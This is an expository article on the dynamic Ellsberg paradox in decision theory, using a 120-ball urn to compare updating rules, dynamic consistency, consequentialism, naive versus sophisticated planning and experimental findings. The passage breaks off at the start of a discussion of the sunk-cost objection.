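# The dynamic Ellsberg paradox: ambiguity aversion and dynamic consistency

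## Why does a two-stage Ellsberg urn force a choice between principles?

The dynamic Ellsberg paradox is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what will happen. It concerns ambiguity aversion, a preference for bets with known odds over bets with unknown, or "ambiguous", odds. Daniel Ellsberg described this preference in 1961 using bets on balls drawn from urns, and economists have since developed many theories of it. The preference conflicts with the classical theory of probability and utility even when the agent makes a single bet. A second problem arises only when information arrives partway through. After hearing news that its plan already allowed for, an ambiguity-averse agent must either abandon the plan or let payoffs that can no longer occur affect its choice.

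### The urn and the single bet

In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) use an urn of 120 balls. Forty are black and the other 80 are red or yellow, but the agent has no information about how many are of each color. An act is a bet on the color of one ball drawn at random, written as its payoffs for black, red and yellow, in that order. For example, (1, 0, 0) pays 1 if the ball is black and nothing otherwise.

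Most people who find Ellsberg's reasoning appealing choose (1, 0, 0) over (0, 1, 0), because the chance of drawing black is exactly 40 in 120, while the chance of drawing red could be anything from 0 to 80 in 120. Likewise, they choose (0, 1, 1) over (1, 0, 1), because red and yellow together make up exactly 80 balls, while black and yellow together could make up anything from 40 to 120.

No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Choosing (1, 0, 0) over (0, 1, 0) would mean that P(black) is greater than P(red). Choosing (0, 1, 1) over (1, 0, 1) would mean that P(red) + P(yellow) is greater than P(black) + P(yellow), and therefore that P(red) is greater than P(black). Risk aversion cannot explain the pattern either, because every bet has the same two prizes.

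Ellsberg's pattern violates the sure-thing principle, an axiom in the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 foundation for expected utility. The axiom says that a choice between two acts must not depend on states in which they pay the same. The acts (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both pay 0 on yellow. Raising that 0 to 1 turns them into (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The axiom requires the preference for black over red to survive this change, but in Ellsberg's pattern it reverses. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) point out in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that Savage used the phrase for a looser idea of dominance that motivated the formal axiom, but most later writers use it for the axiom itself.

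*Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, a survey by Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), reports that experimenters have found the pattern among students, actuaries, trade union leaders and executives. It is far from universal, however. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, by Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), the ambiguity-averse choices had an expected cost of five cents. Around a third of the 157 subjects still made them, and 42% were neutral towards ambiguity. *Ever since Ellsberg*, by Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), examined investment choices with much the same structure as the urn. One state had a known probability of one third, and two others shared the remaining two thirds. The study found mild ambiguity aversion on average and large differences between people.

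Howard Raiffa, an early critic, objected to the pattern with a coin example. Suppose a fair coin decides which of the two favoured bets, (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 1), the agent gets. The chance of winning is then one half whatever the ball's colour. The same is true if the coin decides between the two rejected bets, (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). An agent who prefers each favoured bet to its rival therefore seems to prefer one coin toss to another that offers the same chance of winning for every colour.

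### A rule that produces the choices

Maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, is the best-known rule that yields Ellsberg's choices. The agent holds a set of probability distributions, called priors, and values an act by its lowest expected utility over that set. Hanany and Klibanoff give their agent the priors in which P(black) = 1/3, P(red) is between 1/4 and 5/12, and the remaining probability is on yellow. These priors correspond to having between 30 and 50 red balls in the urn. Payoffs are in units of utility, so the value of each bet is its lowest chance of winning.

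| Act (black, red, yellow) | Chance of winning if P(red) = r | Lowest value over the set |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| (0, 1, 0) | r | 1/4, at r = 1/4 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 − r | 7/12, at r = 5/12 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Since 1/3 exceeds 1/4 and 2/3 exceeds 7/12, the agent makes both of Ellsberg's choices. Any range for P(red) with 1/3 strictly inside it gives the same two rankings. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) uses the same urn with the widest possible range, from 0 to 2/3.

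The table also shows how a maxmin agent can reply to Raiffa. The bets (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) hedge each other, because the first does worst when red is scarce and the second does worst when red is plentiful. A coin toss between them is therefore worth 1/2 to the agent, although their separate values average only 5/12. The agent can accept that Raiffa's two coin tosses are equally good and still reject each ambiguous bet on its own. This preference for hedging causes the agent's difficulty once information arrives.

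### The second stage

In the two-stage game, someone draws the ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent receives the payoff for yellow and the game ends. Otherwise, the agent bets on black or red and wins 1 if the colour is right. Hanany and Klibanoff consider two versions of this game, one in which yellow pays nothing and one in which it pays 1.

Before the draw, the agent can plan which color to bet on if the ball is not yellow. When yellow pays nothing, planning to bet on black yields (1, 0, 0) and planning to bet on red yields (0, 1, 0). When yellow pays 1, the same plans yield (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). These are the four acts of the original problem. If the agent judges a plan only by its payoff in each state, an assumption called reduction, it must rank the plans as it ranked the acts.

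Two further principles govern what happens after the news.

*Dynamic consistency* requires that a plan judged best at the start is still judged best when the planned-for information arrives.

In decision theory, *consequentialism* requires that a choice depend only on what can still happen, not on past options or outcomes already ruled out. It is unrelated to the ethical doctrine of the same name. Mark Machina, who rejects the principle, compared applying it to snipping the decision tree just before the current choice and throwing the rest away.

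Each has obvious appeal, and together they are what allows an economist to solve a long decision problem by working backwards from its last step. With Ellsberg's choices they lead to a contradiction:

1. Before the draw, the agent prefers (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), and (0, 1, 1) to (1, 0, 1).
2. By reduction, its best plan is to bet on black when yellow pays nothing and to bet on red when yellow pays 1.
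3. By dynamic consistency, on hearing "not yellow" it bets on black when yellow pays nothing and on red when yellow pays 1.
4. Once the ball is known not to be yellow, the two versions are identical. The same two colours remain, with the same prizes and the same information about the urn. By consequentialism the agent makes the same bet in both.
5. Lines 3 and 4 cannot both hold.

This argument does not assume maxmin expected utility, so switching to another theory of ambiguity aversion will not help if that theory still yields Ellsberg's choices. Al-Najjar and Weinstein put the point in terms of updating. Suppose the agent's preferences after the news depend only on the news. The agent will then break its plan to bet on red if it favours black, and its plan to bet on black if it favours red.

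Hanany and Klibanoff point out that an agent that gave black and red even odds after the news would be indifferent between them, and so could still carry out both plans without violating either principle. A small change in the stakes removes that possibility. Suppose the bet the agent plans to make pays 0.9 instead of 1. When yellow pays nothing, the black plan is worth 0.3, still more than the 0.25 for red. When yellow pays 1, the red plan is worth 0.625, compared with about 0.583 for black. Dynamic consistency now requires that, with yellow excluded, 0.9 on black is at least as good as 1 on red, and 0.9 on red is at least as good as 1 on black. An agent that prefers more to less cannot accept both. Hanany and Klibanoff get a similar result by adding a third bet to each version.

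### What the agent does if it updates every prior

The contradiction leaves open which principle a given agent will break, and that depends on how it revises its beliefs. The most direct method is prior-by-prior updating, or full Bayesian updating: apply Bayes' rule to every prior in the set and keep all the results. For a prior with P(red) = r,

P(black | not yellow) = (1/3) / (1/3 + r).

Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the probability of black is 4/7 if r = 1/4 (40 black balls among the 70 that are not yellow) and 4/9 if r = 5/12 (40 among 90). P(black) therefore lies anywhere between 4/9 and 4/7, and P(red) between 3/7 and 5/9. A bet on black wins with probability at least 4/9, while the minimum for red is only 3/7, so the agent bets on black regardless of what yellow would have paid.

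The agent thus respects consequentialism but violates dynamic consistency. When yellow pays nothing, it follows its plan. When yellow pays 1, it switches from the planned bet on red to a bet on black. When it made the plan, it valued the red bet, which gives (0, 1, 1), at 2/3 and the black bet, which gives (1, 0, 1), at 7/12.

The switch happens because the news removes a hedge. Before the draw, a shortage of red balls did not hurt the holder of (0, 1, 1), because every missing red ball was an extra yellow one, and yellow also paid. As Machina and Siniscalchi put it, conditioning on "not yellow" breaks this complementarity between the colours. The news also makes black ambiguous, because its share of the whole urn was known exactly but its share of the balls that are not yellow depends on how many of those are red. After the news, the agent therefore faces two ambiguous bets, whereas before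 it could choose a safe one in either version.

The agent's final bet on black depends on this particular set of priors, which treats red and yellow symmetrically. With a wider range for P(red), from 1/4 to 1/2, the agent still makes both of Ellsberg's choices at the start. After the news, however, black guarantees only a 2/5 chance of winning, while red still guarantees 3/7. The agent then bets on red in both versions and abandons the plan it made for the version in which yellow pays nothing.

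### Why expected utility escapes

An agent with one prior never has this problem, and simple algebra explains why. For such an agent the expected utility of a plan is

P(not yellow) × (expected utility of the bet, given not yellow) + P(yellow) × (what yellow pays).

In either version of the game, the yellow term is the same for both plans, so it drops out of the comparison. The rest of each plan's value is the value of its bet after the news, multiplied by a positive number that is the same for both plans. The plan that was better before the draw is therefore the better bet afterwards. For example, with the single prior (1/3, 1/4, 5/12), the agent prefers black by 1/3 to 1/4 when yellow pays nothing and by 3/4 to 2/3 when yellow pays 1. After the news, it still prefers black, by 4/7 to 3/7.

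A maxmin agent cannot cancel the yellow term in this way, because it may evaluate different plans with different priors. It values (1, 0, 1) using the lowest chance of yellow in the set, 1/4. The chance of yellow does not affect the value of (0, 1, 1), because a lower chance of yellow means an equally higher chance of red.

Savage's own method for defining preferences after news runs into the same conflict. It compares two bets, given that the ball is not yellow, by assigning both the same payoff on yellow and checking which the agent would have chosen at the start. The sure-thing principle guarantees that the size of this payoff doesn't affect the choice. Without the principle, the method gives no answer in the urn, because the agent prefers black if the payoff on yellow is 0 but red if it is 1. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, describes consequentialism and dynamic consistency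 as jointly equivalent to Savage's method plus the sure-thing principle.

Several theorems make the connection precise. Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, kept Savage's other axioms but replaced the sure-thing principle with a strong form of dynamic consistency. They showed that the agent must then act on a single probability for each event, which rules out Ellsberg's choices. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, derived both expected utility and Bayesian updating from weaker axioms about choice before and after information. In the other direction, Epstein and Schneider (2003) state as well known that agents who maximise expected utility at every stage are dynamically consistent if and only if they update by Bayes' rule. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) presents this link as the standard justification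 for Bayesian updating in economics.

### Two out of three

Siniscalchi calls the impossibility a folk theorem, since versions of it appear in many papers on choice with known as well as unknown probabilities. In his summary, a theorist can combine any two of consequentialism, dynamic consistency, and full generality in describing attitudes to ambiguity, but not all three.

A theorist who keeps generality and consequentialism must accept that the agent may want to depart from its plan, and must then explain whether the agent anticipates this, as Siniscalchi (2011) does in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*. Keeping generality and dynamic consistency means letting what yellow would have paid still influence the bet. Hanany and Klibanoff do this with updating rules that depend on the agent's earlier choice and options. Epstein and Schneider keep both principles for one fixed schedule of information,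 but they allow only "rectangular" sets of priors, which exclude the set used for this urn. Al-Najjar and Weinstein would instead give up the claim that Ellsberg's choices are rational, and Hill (2020) disputes the accepted argument.

Dropping reduction, the assumption in line 2, also avoids the conflict. An agent who doesn't satisfy it could prefer (0, 1, 1) to (1, 0, 1) as a single bet but plan from the outset to bet on black in the two-stage game. This agent could satisfy both principles, but would value payoffs that are identical in every state differently depending on what they learn and when. Some evidence suggests that ambiguity-averse people treat stages differently. In an experiment that Machina and Siniscalchi report, Yoram Halevy found that subjects who valued a two-stage lottery with known odds the same as its one-stage equivalent were typically neutral towards ambiguity. Hanany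 and Klibanoff still keep reduction, partly because they see little reason for the timing of a draw to matter when the question is how to update beliefs.

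## What happens if the agent decides afresh after learning something?

An agent that keeps consequentialism treats its choice after the news as a new decision. With the priors used so far, when yellow pays 1, it drops its plan to bet on red and bets on black instead. How much it loses by this depends on whether it foresees the switch. A naive agent does not, while a sophisticated one does and plans around it.

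Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that both kinds of agent make irrational choices. Their examples use payoffs of 10 and the widest possible set of priors. The versions below use payoffs of 1 and the set of priors used earlier, so less is at stake, but the agents behave the same way.

### A loss the naive agent does not foresee

Suppose the agent can choose between a free bet, (1, 0, 1), which pays on black or yellow, and paying 0.05 to play the two-stage game in which yellow pays 1.

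The naive agent values (1, 0, 1) at 7/12, or about 0.583. In the game it plans to bet on red, which would give it (0, 1, 1) minus the fee, worth 2/3 − 0.05, or about 0.617, so it pays the fee and plays. But if it learns that the ball is not yellow, it switches to black. It ends up with 0.95 if the ball is black or yellow and −0.05 if the ball is red. This is 0.05 less, whatever the colour, than it would have got from the bet it turned down, (1, 0, 1).

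The agent would pay any fee below 2/3 − 7/12 = 1/12 of the prize. With Al-Najjar and Weinstein's wider set of priors, the limit rises to a third of the prize. Someone who knows how the agent chooses can collect the fee without knowing anything about the urn.

Defenders of ambiguity aversion do not defend this agent. Siniscalchi holds that a rational agent must at least avoid options that are worse in every state, and he regards naivety as a failure of reasoning. The example counts against naive planning, but the loss depends on the agent's false belief about what it will do later, which an ambiguity-averse agent need not have.

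### Paying not to know

The sophisticated agent knows that it would end up betting on black, so the game is worth only 7/12 − 0.05 to it. It therefore turns the game down and takes (1, 0, 1).

Al-Najjar and Weinstein give a second example for this agent. Yellow pays 1 and the agent must bet on black or red, but it can first find out for free whether the ball is yellow. If it doesn't find out, it bets on red and holds (0, 1, 1), worth 2/3. The agent knows that if it learns the ball is not yellow, it will bet on black, so choosing to find out amounts to holding (1, 0, 1), worth 7/12. It would therefore pay up to 1/12 to avoid the information.

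The same agent has no objection to the news when yellow pays nothing, because it plans to bet on black and still does so after the news. Its prospects are worth 1/3 either way. If P(red) could be anything from 1/4 to 1/2, the agent would always bet on red after the news. That would break its plan when yellow pays nothing, so it would pay up to 1/12 to avoid the news. It would not mind the news when yellow pays 1, since it would already plan to bet on red.

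Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who chose not to look at free data should be embarrassed. They find the behaviour especially odd in an ambiguity-averse agent, because theorists introduced ambiguity to describe a lack of reliable information. One would expect an agent who lacks such information to value it more than others do.

### Information and commitment

Siniscalchi replies that the choice does not reveal a dislike of information, because refusing the news also lets the agent commit itself to red. The agent will bet according to its current preferences if it stays ignorant, but according to its updated preferences if it accepts the news.

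He compares this with risk. Someone who prefers an even chance of 10 or nothing to a sure 2 does not necessarily enjoy risk, because the gamble also pays more on average. Testing whether a person likes risk requires holding the average fixed, and testing whether the agent dislikes information likewise requires holding the agent's ability to commit fixed. If the agent could bind itself at the start to bet on red, it would hold (0, 1, 1) with or without the news, and would not care whether it received the news.

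More generally, information never has negative value to an agent that can commit to a plan. The agent can always choose a plan that ignores the news, so the news can only add to its options. This argument requires only that the agent rank all the plans consistently, so it holds even if the agent doesn't maximize expected utility.

In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example, the news has no positive value either, because every act the agent could reach with the news is also available without it. Siniscalchi therefore changes the problem so that the news can help. The agent must now choose between a bet on "black or yellow" and a bet on "red". If it first learns whether the ball is yellow, it can choose its bet based on that.

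| Situation | What the agent does | Resulting act | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No news | Bets on "black or yellow" | (1, 0, 1) | 7/12 |
| News, with commitment | Bets on "red" unless the ball is yellow | (0, 1, 1) | 2/3 |
| News, without commitment | Bets on "black or yellow" in either case | (1, 0, 1) | 7/12 |

If the agent can commit, the information is worth 1/12, because it lets the agent put together an act that neither bet provides alone. Without commitment the information is worth nothing, since the agent will abandon "red" as soon as it hears "not yellow". In a four-state example, also from Siniscalchi, the lack of commitment removes only part of the information's value, so a sophisticated agent may sometimes want news that it cannot fully use.

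This reply explains why an agent might refuse information without having any taste for ignorance, but the refusal still has a cost. Suppose the agent in Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example pays 0.05 not to learn whether the ball is yellow, and bets on red. It holds (0, 1, 1) minus 0.05. If it had accepted the information and still bet on red, it would have held (0, 1, 1) and been 0.05 better off in every state. Its later preference for a different bet is all that prevents this. On Siniscalchi's account this comparison is irrelevant, because a plan that the agent will not carry out is not one of its options.

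### Consistent planning

The policy now called consistent planning comes from the economist Robert Strotz, who studied people whose tastes change over time. In the 1950s he recommended choosing "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". The agent starts with the last decision and works out what it will prefer when it gets there. It then rules out every plan that requires it to do something else, and chooses among the rest using its present preferences.

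An example from Siniscalchi's 2011 article illustrates the procedure and can also be applied to the urn used here. Before the draw, the agent can enter the two-stage game or take a safe option that pays 1/2 if the ball is black or red. Both choices pay the same if the ball is yellow.

| Plan | Value if yellow pays 0 | Value if yellow pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Enter, then bet on black | 1/3 | 7/12 |
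| Enter, then bet on red | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Take the safe option | 7/24 | 5/8 |

The agent knows that it will bet on black if it enters, so it ignores the second row. It enters when yellow pays 0, because 1/3 is more than 7/24, and takes the safe option when yellow pays 1, because 5/8 is more than 7/12. A naive agent would enter in both cases. When yellow pays 1, it would enter intending to follow the best plan in the column but end up following the worst.

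Nobody can directly observe what an agent believes about its own future choices, so economists have often described consistent planning as a game between a person's successive "selves". Siniscalchi shows that this is unnecessary if we look at how the agent ranks whole decision problems at the start. When yellow pays 1, a sophisticated agent prefers a game that offers only red to one that offers only black, but is indifferent between the black-only game and one that offers both colours. Adding black to the red-only game therefore makes it less attractive, which shows that the agent expects to choose black.

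His result covers any theory of ambiguity aversion and any updating rule, but it needs a separate axiom for ties, where several actions are equally good later on. The condition that defines sophistication doesn't cover ties. If he extended it to them, then under most known theories it would imply a version of the sure-thing principle and rule out Ellsberg's choices.

### Is a change of mind like an addiction?

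Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that commitment can be rational. A player in a game may commit in order to influence an opponent, and a smoker may throw away cigarettes because reasoning will not remove the craving. They argue that neither reason applies to the agent with the urn. Its priors and its way of updating them are a model it built to think about the draw, so if the model leads it to pay to avoid information, it can change the model. They doubt that anyone capable of planning for every contingency would stay ambiguity averse after noticing the conflict, partly because they regard Ellsberg's choices as a misapplied habit.

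Siniscalchi has two objections. The first is that the comparison treats the agent as if it were addicted to its model. An agent that dislikes where its model leads can drop it. Theorists should give it as much time as it needs to do so, then study the preferences that remain. If the agent still prefers red before the news and black after it, the reversal can't be blamed on a model the agent hasn't examined.

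Second, he sees no useful line between a craving and a preference for black over red. Both arise from processes in the brain, and calling only one of them a legitimate reason for commitment assumes an answer about which thoughts are rational. He adds that, in formal theories of temptation, throwing away cigarettes is rational because the smoker prefers not to have them around, and that the sophisticated agent's refusal of information is justified in the same way.

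I think the first objection is stronger in form, but it assumes that some agents would keep both preferences after thinking them through.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein doubt that there are many. Both sides accept a test proposed by Gilboa and Schmeidler, under which a choice is rational for an agent who would not regret it after seeing it analyzed, with no new information. Much of the dispute is therefore about how people would react to such an analysis.

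### What people do

Experimenters have instead mostly asked which principle ambiguity-averse people break. In the four experiments below, the experimenters did not explain the conflict to subjects and ask whether they stood by their choices, nor did they offer subjects the chance to refuse information. The experiments can show only whether the agent described in this section resembles real people. They cannot settle what is rational, because most people can make the same error, as Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out about letting sunk costs sway decisions.

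Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009), in *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, tested 90 people in Mannheim with an urn of 30 balls, ten of one colour and twenty of two others in unknown proportions. In the colours used here, subjects chose between black and red, and between "black or yellow" and "red or yellow". They then made both choices again, assuming the ball was not yellow. Each winning bet paid €4.

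After excluding six subjects who seemed indifferent, the experimenters classed 46 of the remaining 84 as ambiguity averse. Of these, 35 (76%) satisfied only consequentialism, six (13%) satisfied only dynamic consistency, and five satisfied neither. Among all subjects who were not neutral towards ambiguity, the first two rates were 79% and 12%. Chance does not explain the result, although random answers would satisfy consequentialism half the time and dynamic consistency only a quarter of the time.

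The 35 consequentialists also tended to switch in the direction that prior-by-prior updating predicts, with about 83% betting on black after the news. The rest bet on red, as they would if they kept only the priors that made the news most likely.

Bleichrodt and colleagues gave their 157 subjects in Rotterdam real news, whereas subjects in Mannheim only imagined it. The experiment used 200 numbered cards, half odd and half even. Each half contained 33 red cards and the same unknown mix of 67 blue and yellow ones. Subjects named one colour to bet on if the drawn card was odd and one if it was even. Naming blue for one and yellow for the other wins on 67 cards, whatever the mix, while naming red for both wins on 66. The experimenters then revealed whether the card was odd or even and let subjects choose again. As in the urn, the news removes the hedge, because a bet on blue alone now has unknown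 odds.

Among the 51 ambiguity-averse subjects, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated consequentialism. Of the 22 who had chosen the hedge, 17 switched to red after the news and only four kept their colour. Another 18 satisfied both principles, but only by naming red for both from the start and giving up a winning card. Bleichrodt and colleagues see this as a shortcut rather than loyalty to a plan. If those 18 are not counted as dynamically consistent, only about 18% of the ambiguity-averse subjects were, close to the 14.5% that they report for the 2012 version of the Mannheim study.

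Neither experiment can separate naive from sophisticated planners. In Rotterdam, for example, subjects did not know they would get a second choice, so they had no reason to plan for it. Georgalos (2020), in *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity*, studied this difference using 58 subjects and 60 investment problems. Subjects could watch 20 balls of three colours tumbling in a transparent machine, too fast to count. They divided tokens among the colours, learned that one colour had not been drawn, lost the tokens on it, and could then redistribute the rest. A sophisticated planner would anticipate the second stage when first dividing the tokens, while a naive one would not. A "resolute" planner would keep to the original division.

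Expected utility best described about half of the subjects. Most of the others were sophisticated, a few were naive and very few were resolute. These classifications depend on the model Georgalos fitted, in which an act's value is a weighted mix of its best and worst expected utility. Georgalos had earlier analysed the same data assuming naive updating, and found that multiple-prior theories predicted the choices of only a small subset of subjects.

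Caferra, Hey and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, found a very different split with a similar method. Students in Bari, 58 with real payments and 58 without, solved 35 two-stage investment problems. Expected utility best described 57% of the paid subjects, while 36% were resolute, 5% were "myopic" and only one person was sophisticated. Myopic subjects treat each decision as their last, which makes them even more short-sighted than Georgalos's naive type.

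The method may account for much of the high share of resolute subjects. When Caferra and colleagues simulated agents that maximised expected utility, their procedure labelled 38% of them resolute, about the same share as among the paid subjects. It also labelled 30% of simulated sophisticated agents resolute. The evidence that ambiguity-averse people tend to decide afresh is fairly good, but it is still unclear how many of them expect to do so.

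## Can an updating rule make the agent keep its plan?

The agents in the previous section updated prior by prior, so they preferred black once they heard "not yellow". An agent that revised its beliefs differently might still want to carry out its plan after hearing this. It would then not foresee changing its mind, so it would have no reason to avoid information.

### Rules that depend only on the news

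Prior-by-prior updating keeps even the priors that gave the news a low probability. In 1993 Gilboa and Schmeidler studied maximum likelihood updating, in which the agent keeps only the priors that gave the news the highest probability and updates those by Bayes' rule.

In the urn, the probability of "not yellow" is 1/3 + P(red), which is highest when P(red) = 5/12, so the agent keeps only that prior. Given "not yellow", the probability of black is then (1/3)/(3/4) = 4/9 and the probability of red is 5/9, so the agent bets on red whatever yellow would have paid. That was its plan when yellow pays 1, but when yellow pays nothing it had planned to bet on black, so it breaks its plan. With prior-by-prior updating, the agent keeps its plan when yellow pays nothing and breaks it when yellow pays 1.

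Gilboa and Schmeidler's own interpretation explains the result. As *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (Cheng, 2021) describes it, the agent values each bet as if it would have received the best possible prize had the news been different. In the urn, the agent acts as if yellow always paid 1, which makes red the better bet. Cheng shows that the interpretation fails for some maxmin agents, but it holds for this one.

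Other rules lie between prior-by-prior updating and maximum likelihood updating. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach, 2015) gives the example of an investor whose three experts put the chance that the economy will not grow at 5/12, 5/6 and 11/12. When she learns that it is not growing, maximum likelihood updating would have her trust only the third expert, although the second gave this outcome nearly as high a probability. Under Kovach's partial Bayesian updating, she keeps every prior that gave the news at least a fraction ρ of the highest probability any prior gave it. Under Cheng's relative maximum likelihood updating, she moves every prior a fraction α of the way towards the priors that made the news most likely. Setting ρ or α to 0 gives prior-by-prior updating, and setting it to 1 gives maximum likelihood updating.

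With either rule, the lowest probability of black in the urn stays at 4/9, while the highest falls from 4/7 towards 4/9. Once the highest drops below 5/9, a bet on red guarantees a better chance of winning than a bet on black, so the agent switches. This happens when ρ passes 4/5 or α passes 1/10. Such small departures from prior-by-prior updating can matter in applications too. Cheng examines a model in which a sender gains by sending ambiguous signals to a receiver who updates prior by prior. If the receiver moves even slightly towards maximum likelihood, the same signals leave the sender worse off than the best unambiguous ones.

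No value of ρ or α guarantees that the agent keeps both plans. The earlier contradiction applies to every rule that depends only on the news, because such a rule satisfies consequentialism. Judging the priors more carefully against the evidence cannot help, because the evidence is the same in both versions of the game.

### Choosing the priors to fit the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff therefore let the agent's updated preferences depend on three things: the event E that it has learned, the plan g that it chose, and the set B of acts that it could have chosen. Their axiom of dynamic consistency is:

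If f is in B and f = g outside E, then g ≽ f given E, g and B.

In words, after learning E the agent must still find its plan at least as good as any other available act that pays the same wherever E is false. Without this restriction on the acts compared, the condition would wrongly treat spreading a fixed budget over several bets as inconsistent, because anyone who does so will always wish, after learning which bet won, that they had put all the money on it.

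To satisfy the axiom, the agent applies Bayes' rule only to the priors under which its plan is the best choice given the news. These are the priors in which black is at least as likely as red if it planned to bet on black, and those in which red is at least as likely as black if it planned to bet on red.

| | Yellow pays 0 | Yellow pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Bet on black | Bet on red |
| Red balls in the priors kept | 30 to 40 | 40 to 50 |
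| P(black) after the news | 1/2 to 4/7 | 4/9 to 1/2 |
| Lowest chance of winning on black | 1/2 | 4/9 |
| Lowest chance of winning on red | 3/7 | 1/2 |

The agent now carries out both plans. These are the widest ranges that satisfy the axiom, and any closed interval inside them also satisfies it. The cutoff is 1/2 because Hanany and Klibanoff let the agent choose its colour by tossing a coin. Doing so wins with probability 1/2 however many red balls there are, so the planned bet has to be at least as good as that.

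The two ranges still share the value 1/2. Hanany and Klibanoff separate them by adding a third bet, a "hedge" that pays 19/36 on black or red and leaves the payoff on yellow unchanged. Before the news, the hedge is worth about 0.31 when yellow pays nothing and 0.65 when it pays 1, so the agent still prefers its original plans, which are worth 1/3 and 2/3. After the news, the hedge is worth 19/36 for certain, and the planned bet must be worth at least that much. P(black) must therefore lie between 19/36 and 4/7 when yellow pays nothing and between 4/9 and 17/36 when yellow pays 1, so the ranges no longer overlap.

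The hedge also changes the agent's beliefs, even though the agent never chooses it. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no rule based only on the news and the chosen plan can satisfy their axiom for every maxmin agent, so some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. The urn's priors are enough to show why. Suppose the plan is (2, 1, 1), worth about 1.33 at the start.

- If the only alternative is (1.6, 1.5, 1), worth 1.325, the agent will keep its plan after "not yellow" only if its lowest probability for black is at least 5/9.
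- If the only alternative is (3, 0, 1), worth 1.25, it will keep the plan only if that lowest probability is at most 1/2.

The plan and the news are the same in both cases, yet the agent needs different beliefs.

The axiom guarantees only that the best plan remains optimal. Hanany and Klibanoff show that no updating rule that leaves the agent with maxmin preferences can always preserve its ranking of the other options too. Such a rule also cannot always prevent a strict preference from turning into indifference. With the ranges in the table, for example, the agent becomes indifferent between its planned bet and a coin toss that it ranked lower before the draw.

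In *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2008) extend the approach to most other theories of ambiguity aversion. One is the smooth model, in which the agent assigns probabilities to different possible compositions of the urn and dislikes it when its chance of winning depends on the composition. Such an agent can keep its plan by reweighting the compositions instead of discarding any. Suppose it thinks that 30 and 50 red balls are equally likely. After "not yellow", Bayes' rule puts the probability of 30 red balls at about 0.44. For a moderately ambiguity-averse agent, Hanany and Klibanoff's rule raises this to 0.47 if the agent planned to bet on black and lowers it to 0.41 if it planned to bet on red. In each case, the shift is large enough to make the agent carry out its plan.

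### Do past risks still count?

All these rules violate consequentialism, since the agent's bet depends on what yellow would have paid. The classic defence of such violations is Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). He describes a mother with one indivisible treat and two children. She does not mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than give it to either directly. If she considered only what could still happen, she would have the same reason to toss again after the coin had landed, and would never hand over the treat. She hands it over because both children have already had their chance. Machina argues that a risk someone has borne is gone in the sense that they have consumed it, but it is still relevant to what they should do next.

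In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson defend this reasoning for coin tosses that decide who gets a good. They suggest that a chance of getting the good is itself a benefit, and that a 1/2 chance can be worth more than half the good. Someone who ignored the result of the toss would take that benefit away. A second toss would also be unfair, because the child who lost the first would have had a 3/4 chance overall and the other child only 1/4.

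Bradley and Stefánsson do not think the argument extends to Ellsberg's bets. Before the draw, the plan to bet on red when yellow pays 1 had a known 2/3 chance of winning. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the chance is no longer known, and the agent gets no lasting benefit from having once faced known odds. An agent who stuck to the plan for the sake of those odds would be ignoring what the news has changed. Bradley and Stefánsson would instead give up reduction, so that an agent could rank a plan in the two-stage game differently from the matching single bet.

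Machina's idea also works less neatly as an updating rule when the odds are unknown. In the version he developed with Schmeidler, which Hanany and Klibanoff discuss, the agent compares its remaining options as if the excluded event still paid what it would have paid under the plan. In the urn, an agent that would have won 1 on yellow still compares (1, 0, 1) with (0, 1, 1), so it bets on red as planned.

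But the preferences this rule produces may no longer fit maxmin expected utility. Suppose someone triples the prizes on black and red after the news. The agent now compares (3, 0, 1), worth 5/4, with (0, 3, 1), worth 7/6, and prefers the bet on black. A maxmin agent would not switch, whatever set of probabilities it had for black and red, because tripling the prizes would triple the value of both bets. Hanany and Klibanoff reject this rule because they want the agent to follow the same kind of theory before and after the news.

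Siniscalchi notes that an agent with a single probability for each event, even one that violates expected utility, can let past risks affect its choices without changing its view of which events are more likely. Under Hanany and Klibanoff's rules, by contrast, whether the agent considers black more likely than red depends on what the bet would have paid on yellow. Siniscalchi takes this as a reason to keep consequentialism when the odds are unknown, even for those who would drop it when the odds are known.

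Hanany and Klibanoff argue, without relying on the mother's case, that an agent choosing an updating rule in advance would choose one of theirs, because it leads to the best outcome by the agent's initial preferences. When yellow pays 1, for example, the agent gets a prospect worth 2/3 instead of 7/12. This is a good reason to adopt the rule before the draw, but it is less clear why the agent should still follow it afterwards, when it could decide afresh.

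### The sunk-cost objection

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that an agent who keeps its plan in this way lets sunk costs influence its choices. In their example, with prizes scaled to 1, the agent can pay S before the draw to raise the payoff on yellow from 0 to 1. It loses S whatever colour is drawn.

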